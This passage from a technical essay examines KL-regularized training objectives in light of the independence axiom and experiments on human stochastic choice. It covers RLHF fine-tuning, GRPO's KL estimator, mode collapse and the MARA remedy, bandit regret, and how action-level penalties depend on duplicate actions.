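If we list several pairs of an item and a menu, then make a new list by shuffling the items among themselves and the menus among themselves, both lists have the same total of u + λ. So the probabilities in the original list can't all be at least as large as their partners in the new one, with at least one strictly larger. Fudenberg and colleagues call this condition acyclicity. They also prove the converse, that if an agent gives every item positive probability and its choices satisfy acyclicity, some u and c of the required kind can explain the agent's choices.

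Acyclicity implies that an agent who picks A more often than B from one menu does so from every menu that contains both, but the odds between them can vary from menu to menu. Luce's axiom, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, requires the odds to stay the same. Fudenberg and colleagues show that, within this family, only the entropy cost satisfies the axiom, apart from linear terms that don't affect choice. The next table compares the entropy cost with one that the economist John Harsanyi used, which is proportional to −log p. Both costs have a weight of 1, and the example now includes an option C with reward 0.5.

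| Cost | Odds of A over B when choosing from A and B | Odds of A over B when C is also available |
|---|---|---|
| p log p | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| −log p | 1.62 | 1.39 |

With the entropy cost, the choice probabilities are the same as in the logit model, where a person adds a new random shock to each option's utility and picks the option with the highest total. Choice frequencies alone therefore cannot show whether someone wants to randomize or just chooses noisily. They also cannot rule out other interpretations of the cost that Fudenberg and colleagues mention: the effort of choosing carefully, or hedging against uncertainty about one's own utility.

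### Hedging between risky gambles

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) turned Machina's idea into a model of choice between gambles for money. The agent uses a fixed preference to pick the best distribution of money it can produce by randomizing over the menu. That preference depends only on the final distribution and must respect first-order stochastic dominance.

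Cautious expected utility is a special case of the model in which the agent has several utility functions. For each function, the agent works out a gamble's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount that is equally good under that function. It values the gamble at the lowest of these amounts. For example, an agent might have two utility functions, one that counts every dollar up to $10 double and another that counts every dollar up to $30 double.

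| Gamble | Certainty equivalent, $10 function | Certainty equivalent, $30 function | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 25% chance of $0, 75% of $30 | $20.00 | $22.50 | $20.00 |
| Y: 67% chance of $10, 33% of $50 | $23.33 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Fair coin flip between X and Y | $21.67 | $21.25 | $21.25 |

X does badly under one utility function and Y under the other, while the coin flip does fairly well under both. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to either gamble. This violates betweenness but not dominance, since neither X nor Y dominates the mixture.

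An agent that randomizes to hedge between two utility functions stops doing so when the options are sure amounts of money. If it can have $20 or $30 for certain, it takes the $30, because both utility functions rank $30 above any mixture of the two. The KL-regularized agent randomizes even between sure amounts, since it prefers choosing A with probability 73.1% to choosing A for certain. If A pays $1, B pays nothing and rewards are in dollars, it would pay up to 31 cents to randomize between them instead of taking the dollar.

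| Theory | Can a mixture beat both of its components? | Does it respect dominance? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | No | Yes |
| Dekel's betweenness theory | No | Yes |
| Rank-dependent utility, pessimistic | No | Yes |
| Cautious expected utility | Yes | Yes |
| Additive perturbed utility, including J | Yes | No |

Fudenberg and colleagues do not impose dominance. Their agent gives every item on the menu positive probability, even when the items are sure prizes and one is plainly better.

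The two models also differ on regularity, the condition that removing an option never makes the agent less likely to choose one that remains. Many models of random choice satisfy it, including the KL-regularized one. Removing C raises the probability of A from 50.6% to 73.1% and that of B from 18.6% to 26.9%.

The cautious agent violates regularity. Suppose it can choose from X, Y and $20.50 for certain. Its best plan is to take X with probability 57% and Y with probability 43%, which it values at $21.43. If X is removed, Y is no longer useful as a hedge, so the agent takes the $20.50 and its probability of choosing Y falls from 43% to 0. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that every agent in their model violates regularity unless it randomizes only between options it finds equally good.

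### Repeated questions and paid coin flips

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked 80 students to choose one lottery from each of several pairs, with payoffs in tokens worth 5 cents. In one part of the experiment, the students saw each question again at intervals, without warning. In another, they knew they would answer the same question three times in a row. Someone whose tastes drift over time has little reason to change their answer within seconds.

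When the questions came at intervals, 90% of the students changed their answer to at least one, compared with 71% when the questions came in a row. On some questions, students could also pay one token to have a computer flip a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once. Most students who varied their answers to consecutive questions said afterwards that they did it on purpose, often to hedge or diversify.

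Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that noise, modeled as a new random shock on every question, could also explain the results for consecutive questions. The paid coin flips are harder to explain this way, because a person who follows expected utility at the moment of choice gains nothing by paying to randomize.

The students randomized almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. One question offered 98 or 103 tokens for certain, and nobody changed their answer when it came three times in a row. In another question, the expected payoffs of the two lotteries differed by 7.25 tokens, and 48% of the students varied their answers. A KL-regularized objective has trouble explaining both results. Suppose all the students had the same objective, with expected payoff as the reward and a uniform reference. To produce the 48%, each student must choose the better lottery 80% of the time, which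 requires a β of about 5.2 tokens. With that β, a student would choose 103 tokens over 98 only 72% of the time, and about 60% of the students should have varied their answers to the first question.

A smaller β would fit the choice between sure amounts. But then about half the students would need to be within a token or two of indifference on the other question, as would similar numbers on the other hard questions. Differences in risk aversion could bring some students that close, but probably not so many on every question.

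A later experiment, which Agranov and Ortoleva summarize in their 2022 overview, let people set the probabilities of receiving a sure amount or a gamble that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances. On average, they wanted to mix the two when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $12. A KL-regularized agent would mix at every amount, although some of its probabilities might be too small to notice or to enter on the screen. A penalty with a finite slope at zero, such as the quadratic one, fits a limited range better.

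The overview also mentions early results in which people who liked to randomize between gains disliked randomizing between losses. The KL penalty alone cannot explain this, because subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves π\* unchanged. If the rewards are in dollars, an agent that mixes between gains of $10 and $9 should mix in the same proportions between losses of $9 and $10.

### Mixing in a dominated option

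Other experiments have found more people who sometimes choose a clearly worse option. In the main experiment of *Stable Randomization*, by Agranov, Healy and Nielsen, 84 people answered each question 20 times on one screen, knowing that at most one of the 20 answers would count. Some questions offered two bets that each paid $25 or $5, but one had a higher chance of paying $25. Choosing the worse bet even once violates dominance. For example, if the better bet wins with probability 75% and the worse one with probability 25%, someone who picks the better bet 15 times out of 20 lowers their chance of $25 from 75% to 62.5%.

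Nearly 70% of participants mixed in at least one of these questions. The experiment also included choices between a risky bet and a sure amount, and two kinds of game. 52% of participants mixed in all four settings and 17% mixed in none, so the tendency seems to depend more on the person than on the setting.

Agranov and colleagues then tested whether people mixed because they expected luck to even out over the 20 draws, but people mixed just as much when a single draw decided the outcome of all 20 answers. In another version, participants answered one question at a time and learned after each answer whether it was the one that counted. Mixing in the dominated bets fell to about 40% and stayed there when the same people went back to the original format. Mixing between risky and safe options did not fall. Some of the dominated mixing therefore looks like a mistake that people can learn to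 avoid.

According to Agranov and colleagues, no theory in which people care only about the final probabilities of each payoff can explain these results. Some perturbed utility models can, if people also care about how they divide their answers between the options. But they find this explanation unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that people mix because they like mixing. The same objection applies to using a KL penalty to explain human choice, unless something else explains why people would have one.

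The most direct test of the dominance violation offers people two sure amounts of money. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, describes such an experiment by Rehbeck and Stelnicki, who found that more than 70% of the mixtures people created included some chance of receiving the lower amount. By contrast, nobody varied their answer when choosing between 98 and 103 tokens. One possible reason for the difference is that asking people to build a mixture encourages them to mix.

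People also randomize between sure outcomes that are hard to rank. Agranov and Ortoleva's overview includes an experiment in which participants could keep €7.50 for themselves, give €5 each to themselves and another person, or toss a coin between the two. About a third chose the coin. When the choice was between money and a mug, both for the participant alone, only 6% chose it. Unless they also value the fairness of the toss, someone who strictly prefers the coin to both allocations violates dominance, because the coin can't produce anything better than the allocation they prefer.

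### Do changing answers carry out a wish to mix?

If Machina is right that people change their answers to carry out a mixture, they should choose about the same mixture when someone offers it to them. The experiments above did not test this directly. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) tested it with 103 students. Each student chose one lottery from each of 37 pairs, and repeated the choice at intervals until they had made it four times. For each pair, the student then chose an urn that set the probability of each lottery to a multiple of a quarter.

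The students chose a mixed urn 945 times. The urn matched the proportions of their earlier answers in only 15.24% of these cases, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reject the idea that people had been carrying out their preferred mixtures.

However, even a perfect randomizer would often fail to match the chosen mixture. Someone who wants a half-half mixture and draws each of four answers independently gets exactly two of each only 37.5% of the time. Over the 945 urns, independent draws with the chosen probabilities would match about 41% of the time. The observed match rate of 15% is still far below this benchmark, which is fairer than 100%.

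People also seem to want more randomness when they design a mixture than they produce when they answer repeatedly. In 472 cases, the student chose an urn that gave a 75% chance to the lottery with the higher expected payoff. In 334 of these, or 71%, the student had earlier picked that lottery all four times. Independent draws at 75% would produce four such picks only 32% of the time.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prefer an explanation based on strength of preference, in which people choose less consistently when the options are closer in value. They point out that the options in each of Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions had expected payoffs within 7.25 tokens of each other, while those in the easy questions differed by at least 15. This weakens the earlier claim that differences in utility could not explain when people randomize. But it does not distinguish noise from a KL penalty, because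 a KL-regularized agent also mixes more when the rewards are closer.

The same is true of their second experiment, in which 225 people could use a free coin flip to make any choice. When the researchers halved all the payoffs, the share of choices made by coin flip rose from 4.66% to 5.48%. In a third experiment, 221 people used a free coin flip 11.89% of the time and one that cost 10 pence 5.88% of the time, and 165 of them never paid for one. A KL-regularized agent pays for a coin flip only if it gains more from mixing than the flip costs, so a KL-regularized model of most people in this experiment would need a small β.

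The results on dominated lotteries are harder to reconcile with a KL penalty. When one lottery in a pair dominated the other, only 4 of the 103 students varied their answers and only one chose a mixed urn, even though the two lotteries had similar expected utilities. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that this is a problem for models that add noise to each option's utility. It is also a problem for the KL-regularized agent, because logit is one of those models and gives the same choice probabilities as the entropy cost.

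### Offering people their own mixture

Adeney recruited 900 people online and kept those who passed comprehension checks and answered enough questions. Participants first mixed two lotteries in whatever proportions they liked. They then chose between their mixture and one of the original lotteries, and could again mix the two. Someone who made the first mixture because it was the best available should now choose it without mixing again.

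Few people chose a coin flip over either option. Among participants who had made a genuine mixture and answered both questions, 14.8% of choices put at least 90% of the weight on that mixture. The figure was 11.4% in a version where participants built the mixture through ten repeated choices. Random answers would have given 18.2%. In a third version, which told participants they would see their earlier mixtures again, the share rose above that level, to 23.7%. Adeney's main result, that under 15% of observations are consistent with convex preferences, therefore holds in only the first two versions. Some participants in those versions may not have recognized their own mixture.

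Between 75% and 79% of choices fit what Adeney calls stochastic choice, in which people lean towards the better option but choose noisily. A choice fit if a participant who had given an original lottery more than half the weight did so again when the alternative was their own mixture, or if one who had given it less than half again gave it less than half. Random answers would pass this test about 60% of the time, so the observed rate is moderately better than chance.

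A KL-regularized agent passes Adeney's test for convex preferences if the penalty applies to the final probabilities of the original lotteries, because it then keeps its mixture. If the penalty instead applies to the two options offered, with a uniform reference over them, the agent mixes again. In the running example, offered A (reward 1) or its own mixture (expected reward 0.731), it would choose A with probability 56.7%, which Adeney's method would classify as stochastic choice. The experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that people hedge over final outcomes, but not against a penalty on the choice between the options offered.

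*Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026) gives a more general test of whether any convex preference could explain a set of observed comparisons. In any finite set of lotteries, at least one must be the worst. If the preference is convex, every mixture of the set is at least as good as that worst lottery, and so is anything the person has ranked at or above such a mixture. If the person strictly prefers each lottery in the set to something in this larger collection, none of them can be the worst, so no convex preference fits. Someone who strictly prefers both A and B to a coin flip between them fails this test.

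The KL-regularized agent always passes, because its preference is convex. But Quah and Tang let the observer also require that the preference respect first-order stochastic dominance. When the observer adds this requirement and A is the better outcome, a single strict preference for the 73.1% mixture over A makes the agent fail.

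## Fine-tuning a language model with a KL penalty

The experiments on human choice had to infer people's objectives from their behavior, but the developers of a language model write its training objective themselves. For many models, they have included a KL penalty.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole completion, which is the text the model writes in response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict which of two completions a person would prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its completions score highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective for this second step as the average, over prompts x, of

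Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π₀(·|x)).

Here y is a completion, r is the reward model's score, π is the policy (the distribution from which the model samples its completions), and π₀ is usually the model before this step. The textbook's reason for the penalty is that reward models make errors, and a policy that maximized only the learned reward might exploit those errors.

For each prompt, the fine-tuning objective is J with whole completions as the options, so the results for two options also apply here. The best policy π\*, proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), gives some probability to every completion that has nonzero probability under π₀, and it scores higher on J than any policy that always gives the same completion.

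### The optimum without the penalty

If β is 0, the objective is just the expected reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the best policy is then degenerate. If one completion has the highest reward, the best policy produces it every time, and if several tie, the best policies produce only those.

They argue that better training would not fix this. A model would still end up at the same optimum if it explored every completion equally, or if its reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation in which models trained on reward alone became less fluent and less varied.

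Korbak and colleagues call the linearity that the independence axiom requires a flaw, but whether it is one depends on what the model is for. A model that always gives the best answer suits someone who wants one correct answer, but not someone who wants ten different story ideas. That person could, however, reward the set of ten for its variety and then maximize expected reward over sets. On this view, the KL penalty makes up for something missing from the reward. Korbak and colleagues reply that even in translation the full distribution is useful, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because the single most likely output is often poor.

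### The optimum as a Bayesian posterior

In Bayesian inference, the posterior probability is the prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence, rescaled. The formula for π\* has the same form, and Korbak and colleagues treat π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, so π\* is the original model updated on the evidence in the reward. In the running example, the prior odds of A over B are 1 to 1 and the likelihood favors A by e to 1, so the posterior probability of A is 73.1%.

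The Bayesian reading is most natural when the reward only separates acceptable from unacceptable completions. Suppose a model gives 60% to one polite reply, 30% to another and 10% to a reply with a curse word. A likelihood of 1 for the polite replies and 0 for the other gives the polite replies posterior probabilities of 66.7% and 33.3%. A developer could get the same distribution without training by discarding each reply that contains a curse word and sampling again.

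J measures closeness to the posterior π\*, so maximizing it means finding the closest distribution, which statisticians call variational inference. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same equivalence to agents that act over many steps, treating a whole sequence of states as one option. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) uses it to interpret a fine-tuned model as a text predictor that has been given extra information, so a heavy penalty means that the predictor updates only modestly on that information.

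The reading explains where the KL term comes from, but it doesn't show that sampling from π\* is a good way to choose. Suppose the posterior really were the probability that each answer is the right one. Always giving A would then be right 73.1% of the time, while sampling from the posterior would be right only 60.7% (0.731² + 0.269² ≈ 0.607). An expected-utility maximizer with these beliefs and a reward for being right would therefore always give A.

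Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They make the stronger claim that RLHF works because it minimizes a divergence. Their evidence is that training on reward without the KL term leads to degeneration, while methods that minimize a divergence without being equivalent to reinforcement learning work well. The first piece of evidence looks weaker now, because several developers train capable models without the penalty.

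### A reward that depends on the policy

There are far too many completions for a developer to compute the KL divergence exactly. The common method is to sample a completion from the current policy and subtract β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a version that spreads this penalty over the tokens and adds the reward model's score at the end. The token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole completion, so the modified reward is

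r′(y; π) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

and its average under π is exactly J(π). This makes J look like an expected utility, with r′ as the utility. But the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires a utility function that stays the same for every lottery, and r′ changes with the policy. In the running example:

| Probability of A | r′ of A | r′ of B | Average (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.307 | not defined | 0.307 |
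| 90% | 0.412 | 1.609 | 0.532 |
| 73.1% | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 20% | 1.916 | −0.470 | 0.007 |

A's reward is 1 throughout, but its modified reward ranges from 0.307 to 1.916. The modified reward is Machina's local utility plus the constant β, so it predicts the effect of a small change in the policy but cannot be used to rank policies that are far apart.

Korbak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They call the reinforcement-learning description of J a redescription, which is correct only for this particular policy-dependent reward and does not explain why anyone would choose that reward.

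### How the penalty enters the gradient

Training repeatedly changes the model's weights by a small step along the gradient, the direction that most increases the objective J. A change in the weights affects J by changing how often the model samples each completion and by changing the modified rewards. The second effect is −β times the average of the gradient of log π(y). That average equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always 1, so the second effect is zero.

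A program can therefore treat r′ as a fixed number at each step, recompute it before the next one, and still follow the gradient of J. An expected-utility maximizer with utilities r′ would take the same step, but the utilities change after every step.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, call this method putting the KL term "in reward". The alternative, adding the term "as loss", averages some function of π(y)/π₀(y) over the samples and differentiates that function directly. They show that the choice of function matters, even when it gives an accurate estimate of the KL divergence. Their analysis assumes that the samples come from the current policy.

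If the function is the log-ratio itself, the program keeps only the effect that averages to zero. The reference π₀ drops out of the gradient, so the term adds noise without holding the policy near π₀. Training then follows the gradient of expected reward alone. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the objective being optimized satisfies independence even though the code contains a KL term.

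Liu and colleagues checked this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on about 7,300 mathematics problems. When they used the log-ratio as the loss, the training curves were almost indistinguishable from those with no penalty.

Half the square of the log-ratio works correctly as a loss because its derivative is the log-ratio times the gradient of log π(y), which is what the "in reward" method uses. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, the gradient of the loss has 1 − π₀(y)/π(y) in place of the log-ratio. The two factors are close when the policy is near the reference. For a completion that has become ten times as likely as under the reference, the GRPO factor is 0.9 instead of 2.3, so it pushes the probability back down less strongly. For one that has become a tenth as likely, the factor is −9 instead of −2.3. In the same experiment, the squared loss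 kept the model closer to the reference and made the reward less variable.

Liu and colleagues describe the GRPO term as a biased approximation to the KL penalty. It is also the exact gradient of another penalty, KL(π₀‖π), which has the two distributions the other way round. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, note that GRPO may have ended up with this "forward" KL by accident. They show that the best policy is then

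π(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the running example, Λ is about 1.707 and A's probability is 70.7%, close to the 73.1% under the usual penalty. The forward penalty is also strictly concave once subtracted, and it is infinite for any policy that never produces something the reference allows. Every pure option therefore scores minus infinity, and the conflict with independence remains.

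### Positive probability without diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty is unique and gives every action a positive probability. It concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the tendency of a trained model to produce only one or a few of the good answers available. The proof is correct, but an answer's probability can be positive and still so small that the model almost never produces it.

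GX-Chen and colleagues start from the odds formula for π\*, which multiplies the reference ratio of two answers by the exponential of their reward difference over β. If two answers have the same reward, the multiplier is 1 and their ratio doesn't change, whatever β is. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics and code, where a program typically gives 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones. So if the original model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, π\* keeps their ratio at 9 to 1.

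Small differences in reward have the opposite effect. If two answers are equally likely under the reference, a reward difference of 0.1 at β = 0.01 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues use β = 0.001, which they describe as common. At that value, the multiplier exceeds 10⁴³. The next table applies the formula to two answers with reference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

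| β | Share of the rarer answer, equal rewards | Share of the rarer answer, reward higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 23.2% |
| 0.0455 | 10% | 50.0% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 99.96% |

When the rewards differ, the two answers are about equally likely only if β is close to 0.0455. If β is below about 0.023, the answer that was more likely under the reference model has a probability of less than 10%. With an entropy bonus, the policy is just as sensitive to small differences in reward.

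Korbak and colleagues say the penalty preserves the original model's diversity, while GX-Chen and colleagues say the objective itself often leads to collapse. Both claims can be true. The penalty preserves exactly as much diversity among equally rewarded answers as the original model had, which may be very little, and a light penalty preserves almost none among answers whose rewards differ.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. Across several random seeds and values of β, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers. That answer was usually 1, which was more likely under the original model.

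The objective explains only part of this result. At the optimum, the probabilities of answers 1 and 2 keep the ratio they had in the original model, so 2 should disappear only if the original model almost never produced it. Any run that settled on 2 moved away from the optimum. Chance may therefore have played a part, since training reinforces an answer more often when it happens to be sampled more often.

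Their remedy, called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. Among the answers that score above some threshold, it picks the one that is most likely under the reference, z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

r(z) + β log(π₀(z)/π₀(y)).

For the 9-to-1 pair with equal rewards of 1 and β = 0.01, the rarer answer's reward rises to 1.022, which makes the two equally likely. For a given z, the added term depends on π₀ but not on π, so the result is an ordinary KL-regularized objective with new rewards. It is as concave as before, but its optimum is more varied.

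With MARA, many runs on the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often and still earned nearly full reward. The results for open-ended chat, with Qwen3-1.7B, were less clear. On a reward model not used in training, MARA scored 1.45 with the usual KL penalty and 1.60 with the forward KL penalty, against 1.32 for GRPO. It averaged 4.14 and 4.62 distinct kinds of answer, respectively, against 3.96 for GRPO and 4.01 for the original model, but the standard errors were about 0.25. By a measure based on meaning, every method, including MARA, produced less diverse answers than the original model. In a drug-design task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, about 4% more than the standard method's 6,569.

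*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the expected-reward term, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards, such as 2/3 and 1/3 for rewards of 2 and 1. This divided reward also depends on the policy. Its average under any policy that uses every outcome is the sum of the rewards, so it cannot be used to rank those policies. The divided reward affects training only if the program treats it as fixed at each step.

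### What strict concavity gives the learner

Strict concavity guarantees a unique best policy. Without the penalty, when only correctness is rewarded, every policy that gives only correct answers is equally good, whether it repeats one answer or spreads its probability over all of them. But J is strictly concave in the probabilities of completions, not in the network's weights, so training may not reach π\*. The network may also be unable to represent π\* exactly.

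Concavity also means that small errors in the reward estimate reduce J only slightly. If a learner in the running example overestimates A's reward by 0.1 and plays the policy that would be best for that estimate, it loses about 0.001 in J. With an overestimate of 0.2, it loses about 0.004. The loss grows with the square of the error because J is flat at its peak.

This speeds up learning in the bandit problem, where regret is the total shortfall in J. After n observations of an option, the error in its estimated reward is typically proportional to 1/√n, so its square is proportional to 1/n. The sum of 1/n over T rounds grows like log T, while the sum of 1/√n grows like √T.

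*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* makes this precise for K options and T rounds. When β is above about √(K/T), its algorithm has regret of at most about (K/β) log² T, ignoring smaller factors, and no algorithm can guarantee better than about (K/β) log T. Below that threshold, regret grows like √(KT), as it does without a penalty. With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, the threshold is about 0.01. The logarithmic bounds apply only to regret measured in J.

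### How far current training uses the penalty

The penalty remains standard in training on human preferences. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalize the KL divergence from a reference model. Some work on agents that use tools also keeps the penalty, including *Learning When Not to Act* (2026).

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasoning and tool use. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* that the developers of GLM-5 removed it to speed up improvement, and that the training recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference model. In TMax, a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to 0. He says developers are dropping the penalty because programs that check answers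 are harder to exploit than reward models, and because in long tasks the more urgent problem is the gap between the policy being trained and the slightly different one that generated the samples.

With β at 0, the objective is linear in the probabilities and satisfies independence. Yet these models have not collapsed to a single completion per prompt, partly because training stops long before the optimum. Lambert also cites evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the original model even without a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* had already noted that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a set level.

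### The objective and the trained model

J ranks policies, and only the training process uses that ranking. The trained network produces completions with certain probabilities. A network that answers A 73.1% of the time need not compare that lottery with any other. Developers could produce the same behavior without a reward by training a network to imitate texts in which 73.1% of the answers are A.

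A model's stated preferences over lotteries can agree with expected utility even though the objective used to train it violates independence. A question such as "Would you rather have $1 for certain or a coin toss for $1?" is a prompt, and "the dollar" and "the coin toss" are two of its possible completions. If the reward for "the dollar" is much higher, π\* gives that answer almost every time.

Tests of current models are consistent with this. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of language models on the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than those that did not. One of them, Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from a sure amount to a gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value became higher. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that larger models assign values to lotteries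 that are closer to the expected utility of the outcomes. Neither study compares models trained with and without the KL penalty, so neither isolates its effect.

Consistent answers may also be weak evidence of what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single utility ranking for each of seven models predicted 94.4% of their remaining choices between outcomes, but the paper reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior.

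Developers could also train a model to satisfy the axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that eliminating axiom violations would make a model's choices consistent without anyone specifying its utilities. If developers rewarded this consistency and kept the KL penalty, they would be training the model to give answers that satisfy independence, using an objective that violates it.

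## Different actions that lead to the same outcome

The KL-regularized objective J scores a policy, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are usually applied to lotteries over outcomes. In the running example, A and B were both the agent's actions and the outcomes it received, so the difference didn't matter. Many agents can reach the same outcome through different actions, and the penalty then depends on which actions they use. *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard objective for tasks with many steps. At each step, the penalty compares the agent's probabilities for its next action with those of a default policy, regardless of the outcomes those actions lead to.

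### Three actions and two outcomes

Suppose the agent has three actions. Action 1 yields A or B with probability 1/2 each, action 2 yields A, and action 3 yields B. The rewards are still 1 for A and 0 for B, β is 1, and the reference gives each action a probability of 1/3.

| Policy | Chance of A | Expected reward | KL penalty | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 for certain | 50% | 0.500 | log 3 ≈ 1.099 | −0.599 |
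| Actions 2 and 3, half each | 50% | 0.500 | log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 | 0.095 |
| All three, a third each | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

All three policies give the same outcome lottery, but with β = 1 the first scores 1.099 less than the third. That is more than the difference in reward between A and B. For other values of β, the first two penalties are β log 3 and β log 1.5.

J is therefore not a function of the outcome lottery. Independence over outcome lotteries assumes that each lottery has one place in the agent's ranking, but here the half-half lottery has many, so the axiom is inapplicable rather than violated. Reduction of compound lotteries, which would make the first two policies equivalent, fails first. J still ranks policies, and that ranking violates independence as before.

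We could rank outcome lotteries by the score of the best policy that produces each one. The half-half lottery then scores 0.500, A with certainty scores 1 − log 3 ≈ −0.099, and B with certainty scores −1.099. The mixture scores higher than both of its components, so this ranking violates betweenness. But the ranking depends on the available actions as well as the outcomes. If we remove action 1 and make the reference uniform over the other two, A with certainty scores 0.307 again.

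### How much of the penalty concerns outcomes

The data-processing inequality compares a penalty on actions with a penalty on outcomes. Let q be the outcome lottery that the policy π produces, and q₀ the one that the reference π₀ produces. Then

KL(q‖q₀) ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) states this for any fixed probabilities that link the first stage to the second, so it holds even if chance affects the outcome, as long as each action has the same chance of each outcome under both policies. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explains that transforming data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. For example, someone who sees only outcome A cannot tell whether it came from action 1 or action 2.

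In the example, the reference also produces A half the time, so all three policies in the table have an outcome divergence of 0. Their penalties come entirely from how they produce the outcomes. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives an identity that, for actions and outcomes, becomes

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(q‖q₀) + Σ q(o) KL(π(·|o)‖π₀(·|o)),

where π(·|o) is the probability that each action was the one taken, given that the outcome was o. If the reference policy produces A, there is a 1/3 chance that it took action 1 and a 2/3 chance that it took action 2. An agent that always takes action 1 therefore has a divergence of log 3 given A, and by symmetry the same given B. An agent that mixes actions 2 and 3 always reaches A through action 2, so its divergence is log(1/(2/3)) = log 1.5.

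The last term is zero if, for each outcome, the policy gives the actions that could have led to it the same relative probabilities as the reference does. *Law invariant risk measures and information divergences* (2015) states this as the condition that the ratio π/π₀ depends only on the outcome. The condition always holds when actions and outcomes correspond one-to-one.

A designer could also penalize KL(q‖q₀) directly. In the three-action example, this gives the two-option objective again, and all three policies in the table score 0.500. The optimal probability of A is then 73.1%, compared with 66.0% under the action penalty, and every policy that produces it scores the same. For example, taking action 2 with probability 73.1% and action 3 otherwise is as good as taking action 1 with probability 53.8% and action 2 otherwise. This objective does rank outcome lotteries, and the ranking violates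 independence as in the two-option case.

### Duplicate actions

The action penalty can also change how often the agent gets each outcome. If the agent in the running example has an entropy bonus and gains a second action that yields A, each action that yields A has weight e and the action that yields B has weight 1, so the chance of A rises from 73.1% to 2e/(2e + 1) ≈ 84.5%. In general, having n actions that yield the same outcome multiplies that outcome's weight by n, which has the same effect as adding β log n to its reward.

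A KL penalty avoids this if the copies split the reference probability that the single action had. With reference probabilities of 1/4 for each of the two copies of A and 1/2 for B, the combined chance of the copies stays at 73.1%.

| Copies of A | Copies of B | Chance of A, entropy bonus | Chance of A, shared reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 84.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 96.5% | 73.1% |
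| 1 | 3 | 47.5% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 21.4% | 73.1% |

With three copies of B, the agent gets the worse outcome more than half the time. Splitting an outcome's reference probability among its copies prevents this because the optimal distribution gives each outcome a weight of exp(r/β) times its total reference probability, however many actions lead to it. The split doesn't have to be equal, so two copies could have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 1/4 each.

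Splitting A's reference probability between its two copies corrects the optimal policy, but J still depends on more than the probabilities of the outcomes. If each copy has a reference probability of 1/4, an agent that always gets A scores 1 − log 4 ≈ −0.386 by using only one copy and 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.307 by using both equally.

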